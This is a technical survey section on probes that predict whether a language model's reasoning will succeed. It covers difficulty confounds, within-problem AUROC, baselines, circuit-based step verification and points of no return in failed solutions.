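Besides specific quantities such as subtotals, researchers have looked in a model's activations for information about whether its eventual answer will be correct. They use a *correctness probe* to try to predict this. Developers could use a reliable probe to stop failing solutions early or flag doubtful answers. Some papers also take a successful probe as evidence that the model assesses its own reasoning. For that, the probe has to detect how a particular attempt is going, not just how hard the problem is.

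### How to build a correctness probe

Researchers train a correctness probe like any other, with the correctness of the model's final answer as the label. The simplest kind, a logistic regression, computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is an activation, training sets w and b, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct.

*Token and layer.* Many studies use the last layer, or try several layers on the training problems and keep the best. The choice of token matters more. At the end of a finished solution, the activation can encode the answer itself, so the probe may be checking an answer instead of predicting one. Finding a point before the answer is hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes an earlier test that cut each response at the line for the final answer. A later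 audit showed that 56% of the responses to one set of logic questions had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. In a test on GSM8K, Kirin cut some solutions where the correct number first appeared, so the position of the cut depended on the label.

Most probes are trained on labels that each come from a single attempt, marked right or wrong. The label depends partly on luck, because a model that solves a problem 60% of the time will sometimes fail. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) sampled many completions of a partial solution and trained a probe to predict the share that were correct. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. Lower is better, but the score also depends on how often the model succeeds. For example, if 90% of answers are correct, a probe that always predicts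 0.9 scores 0.09.

A limit on response length can also distort labels. In Kirin's test on GSM8K, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. When the limit was 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading program could read were correct. A probe trained on the responses from the 224-token limit would largely have predicted which solutions run long.

The training and test sets need different problems. Otherwise, the probe can recognise a problem and repeat that problem's label from the training set. Kirin reports making this kind of mistake in earlier work on the same model, by randomly splitting rows of data when several came from the same source item.

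### Strong results from three designs

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such words to divide solutions into chunks that each contain an intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted these answers and compared them with the answer key. The researchers saved the last layer's activation at the last token of each chunk and trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from it whether the chunk's answer was correct. They used 80% of the training data to fit the probes and 20% to choose between them, then tested the chosen probe on separate problems. The chosen probe was often purely linear.

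They tested six open reasoning models. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH (a dataset of competition problems) and 0.67 on a set of logic questions. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it exceeded 0.9 on AIME, though that test set has only 30 problems. The probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an *expected calibration error* of 0.01 to 0.14 across models and datasets. This error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers, among predictions of similar size.

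A probe trained on MATH did as well on GSM8K as one trained on GSM8K, but reached only 0.63 on the logic questions. The researchers also tried to predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and peaked at 79%. About 77% of the intermediate answers in this dataset were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as the probe at its peak.

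The probe could still save computation. When Zhang and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a score above 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while a probe-based rule that used a similar number of tokens reached 87.4%. But a probe that measured only a problem's difficulty would also beat the fixed rule, because it would stop sooner on easy problems, where the first answer is usually right.

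David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly almost as soon as it began to write. Qwen3-8B wrote one solution to each of 1,500 MATH problems, half of them easy and half hard, with a limit of 512 tokens. David pooled the last layer's activations over the four most recent tokens, compressed the result to at most 128 numbers, and fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the problems. After four reasoning tokens, the AUROC on the remaining problems was 0.84. The best baseline using solution length and next-token uncertainty reached 0.59, at eight tokens.

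Four tokens hold only a few words, but attention layers can bring information about the whole problem into their activations. In David's data, the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. From these figures, a score based only on the easy or hard label would have an AUROC of about 0.77. Most of the probe's advantage over chance could therefore come from a label that existed before the model wrote anything. The probe still reached 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, but difficulty also varies within each group. The token limit is another concern, because 566 solutions were unfinished at 512 tokens and some were probably counted as wrong only for that reason.

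The highest score comes from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026). They trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to 100 problems, using the activation at the last token of each solution. On 200 other problems, the probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for measuring agreement among five sampled answers and 0.674 for asking the model how confident it was. Probes on four other models had held-out scores between 0.724 and 0.852.

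Yuan and colleagues also tested the probe after the model's first reasoning step. It scored 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used word counts from that step. They conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them, because Qwen2.5-3B rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on wrong solutions and 4.87 on correct ones. But a model can encode that a problem is hard without having detected an error, and word counts from one step are a weak measure of the information in the text.

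### Control tasks

A probe's score can also reflect what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Their measure, *selectivity*, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

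| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three did equally well on the real task, but the large network could also memorise most of the random tags. Its 97.3% on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech.

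*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe for that task just memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This number also reflects how hard the probe is to learn, so a probe that has to memorise its labels scores badly.

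To test a correctness probe, researchers could give every attempt at a problem the same random label and train the probe on these labels. If the probe predicts the labels on the test set, the training and test sets probably share problems. If they share none, the score should be close to chance. The score is worth measuring because chance is not always the right reference. In a related experiment, Kirin used shuffled labels to train probes to rank finished answers. The probes picked a best answer 33% to 42% of the time, although chance was 28%, and Kirin could not explain the difference.

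Control tasks don't detect the difficulty confound, because a probe that uses difficulty has not memorised anything. The activations contain information about difficulty, and that information predicts success on new problems.

### Pooled and within-problem AUROC

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that shows how much difficulty can contribute to an AUROC. Suppose a model makes several attempts at each problem. Of the M pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt, M_w consist of two attempts at the same problem and M_b of attempts at different problems. Let W_w and W_b be the numbers of pairs in each group where the correct attempt has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Then

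AUROC = (W_w + W_b) / M = (M_w/M) · (W_w/M_w) + (M_b/M) · (W_b/M_b)

The fraction W_w/M_w is the AUROC within problems, and W_b/M_b is the AUROC between problems. Writing λ for M_w/M gives

pooled AUROC = λ · within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) · between-problem AUROC

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so all within-problem pairs are ties and the within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5.

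The weight λ is usually small. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of ten problems. It succeeds 17 times on each of five easy problems and 3 times on each of five hard ones. That gives 100 correct and 100 wrong attempts, or 10,000 pairs. Each problem supplies 17 × 3 = 51 pairs of its own, so 510 pairs are within problems and λ is about 5%. A probe that only tells easy problems from hard ones scores 0.50 within problems. Of the 9,490 pairs between problems, it ranks 7,225 correctly and ties on 2,040, which gives 0.87. The pooled AUROC is

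0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.87 ≈ 0.85

A probe that ranked attempts at the same problem perfectly, but was no better at ranking attempts across different problems, would score about 0.88. The pooled score is therefore nearly the same whether a probe uses no information about the attempt or ranks attempts at the same problem perfectly.

With one attempt per problem, as in David's experiment, there are no within-problem pairs and λ is zero. Researchers can then only test whether the probe adds anything to a baseline that uses the question.

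### How far difficulty explains the results

Bulut first measured how well difficulty alone can predict success. For each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 problems, he estimated difficulty from the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the estimate depended only on whether that attempt had succeeded. This method uses neither the text of the solution nor the model's activations, yet its AUROC was 0.873. The same method reached 0.917 on graduate-level science questions answered by Llama-3.3-70B.

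These scores are as high as many published results for probes, but they don't prove that those probes rely on difficulty, because the problems and models were different. The proxy also needs the correct answer to grade the other attempts, so it only works on questions whose answers are already known.

Bulut then tested a probe directly, following David's method closely. He used a public collection of solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 128 MATH problems, with 256 solutions per problem, and ran the recorded text through a compressed version of the model to recover the activations. On eight solutions per problem, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, almost the same as David's 0.84. He also evaluated the same probe separately within each of the 22 problems that had enough correct and wrong solutions. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and the within-problem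 averages give more weight to problems with more failures.

| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 (0.735–0.919) | 0.496 (0.466–0.527) |
| 8 | 0.678 (0.503–0.835) | 0.481 (0.461–0.502) |
| 16 | 0.586 (0.461–0.706) | 0.495 (0.467–0.526) |
| 32 | 0.561 (0.422–0.702) | 0.525 (0.494–0.555) |
| 128 | 0.548 (0.425–0.664) | 0.515 (0.491–0.542) |
| 512 | 0.547 (0.428–0.656) | 0.497 (0.468–0.526) |

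The within-problem result at four tokens is strong evidence that this probe's predictions carried almost no information about the individual attempt. Weighting every within-problem pair equally gives 0.515, which is also consistent with chance.

The results in the later rows don't match as well. David's AUROC stayed around 0.8 for more than 100 tokens, while Bulut's was close to chance after 16. Bulut suggests that the activations initially carry information from the prompt, which then fades. That doesn't explain why it faded so much more slowly in David's experiment. The models were different, and David's 512-token limit may have helped the probe if the probe could predict which solutions would be long.

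A probe trained on all the problems together might also miss a weaker signal about the individual attempt. To check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation before training. The within-problem AUROC was then 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588). He also trained a separate probe for each problem, and after four tokens these probes worked well for three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without much reasoning. He ran these checks after seeing the main results, so they are exploratory.

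#### The pre-registered test

Bulut also set the analysis plan for a separate experiment before looking at its outcomes. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted 89 MATH problems. The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, simple counts such as the number of operators, and which model was answering. Bulut then added 15 measures of the model's first 512 tokens, including its uncertainty about the next token and how much its activations changed.

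On the test problems, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 before rounding (95% interval −0.054 to +0.167). This is compatible with either no gain or a large one. The test used 33 attempts at 17 problems, and it was so noisy that leaving out the official difficulty level raised the baseline to 0.914. The 15 measures also only summarise the activations, so a probe with access to the full activations might have found more.

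The within-problem result from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is much more precise, but it covers only one model, one subject and the start of the solution. Bulut acknowledges that activations at intermediate answers, or in larger models, could contain more information about the attempt.

#### Comparing a partial solution with a fresh start

The same paper applies this logic to apparent breakthroughs in a solution. Researchers often look for breakthroughs by cutting a solution off at different points and letting the model continue from each one. A sudden rise in the success rate may mean that the model has just produced a crucial step, or only that the remaining work now fits within the token limit.

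Bulut therefore compared each partial solution with new attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Across the 178 combinations of model and problem, only one partial solution had a large advantage that a fresh start with up to 4,096 tokens did not match. Continuing a partial solution still beat restarting in all nine cases where the budgets matched exactly. Partial solutions mostly saved tokens, rather than making it possible to reach answers that a fresh start could not.

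### Comparing two answers to the same question

Kirin's results are the best evidence in this literature that a probe can detect more than a question's difficulty. They come from Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model answered synthetic logic questions that give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe used activations averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response. Kirin excluded responses that had already stated an answer.

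On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's probabilities for the tokens it wrote. Kirin then tested 1,164 harder questions and added facts about each question, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof, to the baseline. The baseline scored 0.681 and the activations 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (interval −0.006 to 0.109). Kirin's results, like Bulut's, indicate that across questions, difficulty predicts much of what a probe predicts.

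Kirin also compared correct and wrong answers to the same question. Among 73 such pairs from 43 test questions, the probe gave the correct answer the higher score 74% of the time, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The baseline did so 52% of the time. Question difficulty cannot explain this difference, because both answers in a pair are to the same question.

The signal may still have little to do with the quality of the reasoning. In 78% of all 237 pairs from this question set, the wrong response gave its answer sooner than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong response gave its answer sooner, but only 52% of the others. It may therefore have detected that the model was rushing to an answer. This resembles Bulut's finding that failed solutions to two of the problems were unusually short.

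Much of the information was also in the text. A classifier based on word counts in the prompt and the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, ranking 75% of the test pairs correctly. The result hasn't generalised yet. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, and with another version of Ouro it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly. Both intervals include 50%.

Kirin and Bulut are compatible. Kirin shows that activations can contain information about an attempt. Bulut shows that a high pooled AUROC is no evidence of such information, but never claims that activations contain none. Kirin's probe also covers many more tokens, on a different task.

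#### Choosing between solutions

Yuan and colleagues also ran a small within-problem test. They generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both kinds, and the difference in scores had a Cohen's d of 0.55. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below the pooled 0.953. For Qwen2.5-14B, d was only 0.13. For the one reasoning model in the study, wrong solutions scored higher on average than correct ones, though only 14 problems had both kinds.

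They also used the probe to choose the best of several solutions, which is another test of whether it can distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B generated 12 solutions per problem, and at least one was correct for 88% of problems. Choosing at random gave 56% accuracy, the probe 62%, and a majority vote 75%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached 70%, slightly worse than random choice.

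Yuan and colleagues interpret this, along with failed attempts to steer the model, as evidence that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But selection doesn't need a causal signal, because the solutions are already complete and the probe only has to rank them. A simpler explanation is that the probe mostly measures problem difficulty, which is the same for all 12 solutions.

Difficulty might also help to explain why attempts to improve answers with such probes have disappointed, since detecting that a problem is hard doesn't show a model how to solve it. Luo and colleagues had a model ask questions about its own solution when a probe predicted failure, but this was as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to correct a wrong one. Kirin tried steering and several other methods without success.

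### Baselines a probe must beat

A fair baseline depends on the claim being made. A developer who wants to send hard questions to a larger model doesn't need to control for question difficulty, because difficulty is what they want to measure. Claims about how a particular attempt is going require much stricter comparisons.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a probe shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
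| Question features | Difficulty level, topic, length, keywords | It has more than a few simple facts about the question |
| Activation at the end of the prompt | The model's state before it writes anything | The attempt adds information to the prompt |
| Length | Tokens written so far, or in the whole solution | It does more than detect long solutions |
| Confidence in the output | Token probabilities, agreement between samples, the model's own verdict | It adds to what the output already reveals |
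| A trained text reader | The same tokens as the probe | The information is hard to extract from the text |
| Within-problem ranking at chance (0.5) | Correct and wrong attempts at the same problem | It detects more than difficulty |

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example of why question features matter. If a test mixes easy questions about old facts with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can predict correctness by detecting a mention of 2025. Adding questions about obscure old facts that the model gets wrong breaks this link between date and correctness. According to the paper, most probing studies omit a baseline of question features.

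The activation at the end of the prompt is a stricter baseline, because it can already encode how hard the question is for the model. When Kirin included this baseline on the harder logic questions, the activations from the first 48 tokens still improved the AUROC by 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089).

Length can be a strong baseline. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), which is mainly about finding the step that goes wrong, reports a pooled evaluation in which two probes scored below a simple length rule in all 20 runs. Adjusting for length can also reverse a finding. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured how directly activations move from the start of a solution to its end. Harder problems seemed to produce less direct paths because their solutions were longer. After the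 researchers adjusted for length, harder problems had more direct paths, so controlling for length does not remove the difficulty confound.

For confidence in the output, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses three measures. One is the model's average uncertainty over the tokens it writes, and another is how often three sampled answers agree with its default answer. For the third, the model judges whether its answer is correct, and the researchers compute

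P(True) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

Probes should be compared with a stronger text-based classifier than one that uses word counts. On Kirin's first set of logic questions, the probe beat a word-count classifier by 0.118 in AUROC, but a fine-tuned language model matched the probe. Even a probe that beat every text-based classifier might not track the quality of the reasoning, because activations can also encode the answer the model is going to give.

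Researchers should add the probe to the combined baselines and test whether the score improves on new problems. The result depends on how they combine the two. Kirin originally compressed 24,576 activation values together with a handful of baseline measures, which left the baseline measures with almost no weight. The "combined" probe was in effect the activation probe alone, so the comparison could not show what the activations added. Compressing only the activations fixed this.

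Zhang and colleagues' data include correct and wrong intermediate answers to the same problem, so comparing their probes' performance within problems may not require new solutions. Bulut predicts that the probes would perform substantially worse in this comparison than reported. The comparison would need to control for each answer's position in the solution, since later answers may be more likely to be correct and a probe could learn to recognise how far the model has got.

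## Finding the step that goes wrong

Correctness probes predict whether a whole solution will succeed. To debug a model or fix a failing solution, researchers also need to know which step made it fail. This could be the step where the model wrote something false or the step after which it had no realistic chance of reaching the right answer, and the two are often different.

Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000. The correct answer is 2,001,000. The table shows a made-up attempt. To estimate the model's chance of reaching the correct answer after each step, a researcher lets it continue from that point eight times and counts how many of its answers are correct.

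| Step | Text | Valid? | Correct answers in 8 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The problem alone | – | 6 |
| 1 | "Pair the first number with the last: 1 + 2,000 = 2,000" | No | 4 |
| 2 | "Check: 1 + 2,000 = 2,001, so every pair adds up to 2,001" | Yes | 7 |
| 3 | "I'll add the 1,000 pairs one at a time: 2,001, 4,002, 6,003" | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | "8,004, 10,005, 12,006" | Yes | 0 |

The only false statement is in step 1, and the model corrects it immediately. Step 3 contains no error, but it begins a list of a thousand totals, and the model runs out of tokens before finishing it. A program that checks arithmetic would flag step 1, whereas someone who wanted the attempt to succeed would restart it from the end of step 2. The two definitions can also pick out the same step, such as one with a sign error that the model never corrects.

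### Turning a step into a graph

*Circuit-based Reasoning Verification* (CRV) looks for invalid steps. Zhao and colleagues at Meta introduced it in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, on the hypothesis that faulty steps have attribution graphs with a different structure from sound ones. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in four stages:

1. They train a transcoder for each MLP layer and put it in the layer's place. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active on one token.
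2. For each step, they draw an attribution graph at the step's last token. They start from the most likely next tokens and trace influence back through the active features to the input.
3. They keep the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence, and summarise what remains in a fixed list of statistics.
4. A classifier that combines many small decision trees (gradient boosting) turns the statistics into a score for how likely the step is to be incorrect.

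Some of the statistics, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token, describe the computation as a whole. Others describe how active and influential the features are, and which layers they are in. The rest describe the graph's shape. For example, its density is the number of edges divided by the largest number possible, or E/(V(V − 1)) for a graph with V nodes and E edges. A graph with 50 nodes and 245 edges has a density of 0.1.

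The researchers trained the classifier on labelled steps. They had the model solve Boolean expressions, made up of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not", and arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, labelled each step. The solving model also wrote out the simplified expression after each step, and a program checked whether it still had the same value as the original. The researchers kept only the steps on which both methods agreed. For GSM8K, they used Llama's labels alone.

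They also discarded everything after a solution's first incorrect step. In one Boolean solution, the model dropped a pair of brackets and then evaluated the altered expression correctly. The later steps are valid given what came before, but people disagree about whether to call them correct.

The table compares CRV's AUROC with those of the best baseline and a linear probe on each step's average activation.

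| Task | Share of steps that are incorrect | CRV | Best baseline | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

The arithmetic result is strong, but CRV would still raise too many false alarms for practical use. When it catches 95% of the incorrect arithmetic steps, it also flags 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, it would correctly flag about 114 and wrongly flag about 3,660. The researchers present CRV as a scientific instrument because building a graph for every step takes far too much computation for routine use.

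The Boolean dataset contains only about 250 incorrect steps, so the test set would have about 50, which gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. CRV's lead over the best baseline is therefore probably real. However, when the researchers replaced gradient boosting with a random forest, which is also built from decision trees, the AUROC on the same graph statistics fell to 0.617. The choice of classifier made little difference on arithmetic and GSM8K.

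### Which errors the labels include

The labelled arithmetic steps do not seem to be a representative sample of the model's errors. According to the paper's accuracy figures, the model answered about 9,250 of 40,000 expressions incorrectly. Each of those solutions should contain at least one incorrect step, but the dataset has only about 1,900 such steps. The rule that both methods must agree may have removed most of the rest, and the researchers acknowledge that it tends to filter out ambiguous errors. The AUROC of 0.925 may therefore apply mainly to errors that are easy to recognise.

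GSM8K has the opposite problem. The model answered about 319 of the 1,319 test questions incorrectly, but the dataset contains about 577 first errors. If the researchers used one solution per question, at least about 258 solutions were marked as containing an error but still reached the correct answer. The judge may have been wrong about some of these. In others, the model may have corrected its mistake, as in step 1 of the example, or the mistake may not have affected the answer.

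Human checks of the judge give limited reassurance. On about 700 steps from the synthetic tasks, the judge agreed with the annotators' consensus 84.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was only 0.26, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 79% agreement. The annotators also agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.42). The sample did not include GSM8K. The researchers reviewed some of the GSM8K labels by hand but don't report an agreement rate.

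### What the classifier might be detecting

A classifier that had learned a general sign of faulty reasoning should also work on new tasks. The table shows the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

| Training data | Boolean test | Arithmetic test | GSM8K test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
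| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

After training on arithmetic, CRV did worse on GSM8K than the best baseline, although GSM8K problems also require arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks have different structural patterns. Alternatively, the classifier may recognise the kinds of step that the model often gets wrong, such as multiplying large numbers. This would be the difficulty confound again, but for individual steps. It would also explain the poor transfer, because each task has its own kinds of difficult step.

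CRV kept its advantage when the researchers looked separately at expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators, so expression length does not explain the arithmetic result. But steps within an expression also differ in difficulty, and none of the baselines uses the step's text. A classifier given only the operation, the size of the numbers and the step's position would be a useful control. Position could help identify incorrect steps because the researchers cut each solution at its first error, so an incorrect step always comes last.

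The timing of the graph also matters, because at a step's last token the wrong result is already in the text. The classifier could therefore be detecting how the model processes a mistake it has just written instead of the calculation that produced it. When the researchers drew the graph at the end of the previous step, the AUROC fell to 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.687 on Boolean expressions, and stayed at 0.703 on GSM8K. Much of the signal therefore exists before the model writes the step, so the classifier could be detecting either difficult steps or faulty calculations.

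On arithmetic, the statistics for the graph's shape contributed less than those for activity and influence. Removing the shape statistics reduced the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the activity and influence statistics reduced it to 0.883. The paper does not test a classifier that uses the transcoder features' activity without building a graph, so it's unclear how much the graph adds.

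Other work gives mixed support for diagnosing failures from graphs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compares 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers per dataset from a model that answers questions using retrieved documents, and finds clear differences in graph density and other graph statistics. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analyses 57 failures on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests, 23 of them with detailed graphs, but finds no structural measure that sorts them into clearly separate types. Graph statistics may be more useful for detecting that an answer is wrong than for explaining why.

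### Repairing a calculation with one feature

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct errors that CRV had found. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98 and 98 + 7 = 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. The statistics that most influenced the classifier indicated an unusually active feature in a late layer, which the researchers traced to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. They reran the solution up to that step and set the feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

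In a second case, they amplified a feature instead. For −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model correctly reached 41 inside the brackets but then wrote −1 − 41 = −42. After they amplified a multiplication feature, it wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

In two hand-picked cases, changing a multiplication feature changed the model's next operation. This doesn't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that CRV's signatures are causally implicated in errors. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the probabilities of the next token, so switching it off may do little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely. In the first example, the obvious alternative was to add 7, which happened to be right. The researchers don't report whether the classifier gave the repaired steps better scores.

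A stronger test would apply the same rule to every flagged step, then count how many errors it repairs and how many correct steps it breaks. Researchers could compare the results with those from suppressing a random feature that is about as active, or from letting the model write the step again. They should also suppress the multiplication feature in steps where multiplication is correct. If the model then adds instead, the feature controls the choice of operation and is not specific to errors.

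These results also describe a modified model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the solutions, but the graphs come from a version with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. The paper shows that the transcoders' training loss levelled off, but it doesn't report how often the two versions give the same answers. If an error arises in the part of a layer's output that a transcoder fails to reproduce, the transcoder's features cannot explain it. Researchers could test the repair on the original model by subtracting the multiplication feature's contribution from the MLP layer's output.

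### Why the simple probes did so badly

Simple probes have detected errors well in other studies, so the linear probes' AUROC of 0.53 to 0.56 may overstate how much more informative CRV's graphs are than raw activations.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions of three-digit numbers and saved its activation at the equals sign, before it wrote the sum. They trained one probe to predict the first digit that the model was about to write, and another to predict the correct first digit. If the two probes disagreed, they predicted an error. One version of the probes projects the activation x onto a plane and converts the resulting angle into a digit:

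θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x), digit = 10θ/2π

For example, half a turn corresponds to the digit 5. Most of the error detectors were more than 90% accurate in late layers, on a test where half the model's answers were wrong.

The probe for the correct digit could in principle have done the addition itself. To check, the researchers trained probes on layer 5. These probes could recover the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could not reliably predict the sum until much later layers. This suggests that the late-layer probes were detecting a result the model had at least partly computed, though the numbers might also be easier to combine in later layers.

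The detectors remained 80% to 90% accurate on steps from GSM8K problems that need only addition. When the researchers made the model redo the steps a probe had flagged, it corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps without making any correct ones wrong.

The probe in *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) is a small transformer with under 10 million parameters that reads activations from every layer at every token of a step. The researchers trained it on about 32,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. They report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which measures how well a detector ranks incorrect steps above correct ones when errors are rare. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of steps that are incorrect.

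On GSM8K, the probe's AUPR was 0.673, compared with 0.061 for random scores. CRV's AUPR was 0.143 on a dataset with almost the same share of incorrect steps. These results aren't directly comparable, because the models, labels and amounts of training data differ, and Zhao and colleagues discarded the steps after each first error. Still, the gap suggests that activations contain more information about errors than the linear probes in the CRV study indicated.

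Those probes had several limitations. They used the average activation over a whole step, which could dilute a signal present at one token, although a version that used only the last token did slightly worse. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K, the layer selected using validation data was layer 0, which contains each token's vector before the model has processed it. The average of these vectors gives a probe little information beyond which words and numbers the step contains. With so few incorrect steps, a small validation set may also have been unreliable for choosing the best layer.

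*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes such comparisons fairer by giving the same logistic classifier either attention statistics or the activation at a step's last token, so only the input differs. It also adds simpler attention features to each method to test whether they bring the same gains as the features it proposes.

Strong results from activations may not transfer either. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, treat a solution's first error as an unusual movement between successive activations. One of their detectors uses the step labels to choose which directions in activation space to examine, and it performs stably across models and datasets. They trained a second detector to imitate it without labels, which beat the baselines on familiar data but did not transfer reliably. Only the second detector can be used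 on unlabelled solutions, so the first one's stability is of limited practical help.

### When a solution becomes unrecoverable

In October 2026, Subhnil and colleagues addressed the other meaning of a bad step in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They measured a model's prospects with *rollouts*, which are fresh continuations from the same partial solution. If V_t is the probability that a continuation from step t ends with the correct answer, they estimate it as

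V_t ≈ (continuations from step t that end correctly) / (all continuations from step t)

They then define the best value still to come in the same attempt as

V*_t = the largest of V_t, V_t+1, …, V_T

where T is the last step. The *point of no return* is the first step at which V* is 0.1 or less. In the imaginary attempt, the estimates for steps 0 to 4 are 0.75, 0.5, 0.875, 0 and 0. V* is therefore 0.875 up to step 2 and 0 from step 3, which makes step 3 the point of no return.

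Using the largest later value keeps a temporary dip from counting. If all eight continuations from step 1 had failed by bad luck, the seven successes from step 2 would have shown that the attempt could still succeed.

The researchers sort incorrect solutions into three types:

- A *capability gap* is unrecoverable from the start, so V* is at most 0.1 before the model writes anything.
- A solution with a point of no return is recoverable at first and becomes unrecoverable partway through.
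- A *near miss* remains recoverable at every point the researchers tested, although it ends with the wrong answer.

Each type calls for a different response. For a capability gap, a developer might send the problem to a stronger model. For a point of no return, they might restart the solution from just before it, and for a near miss, they might let the model try again.

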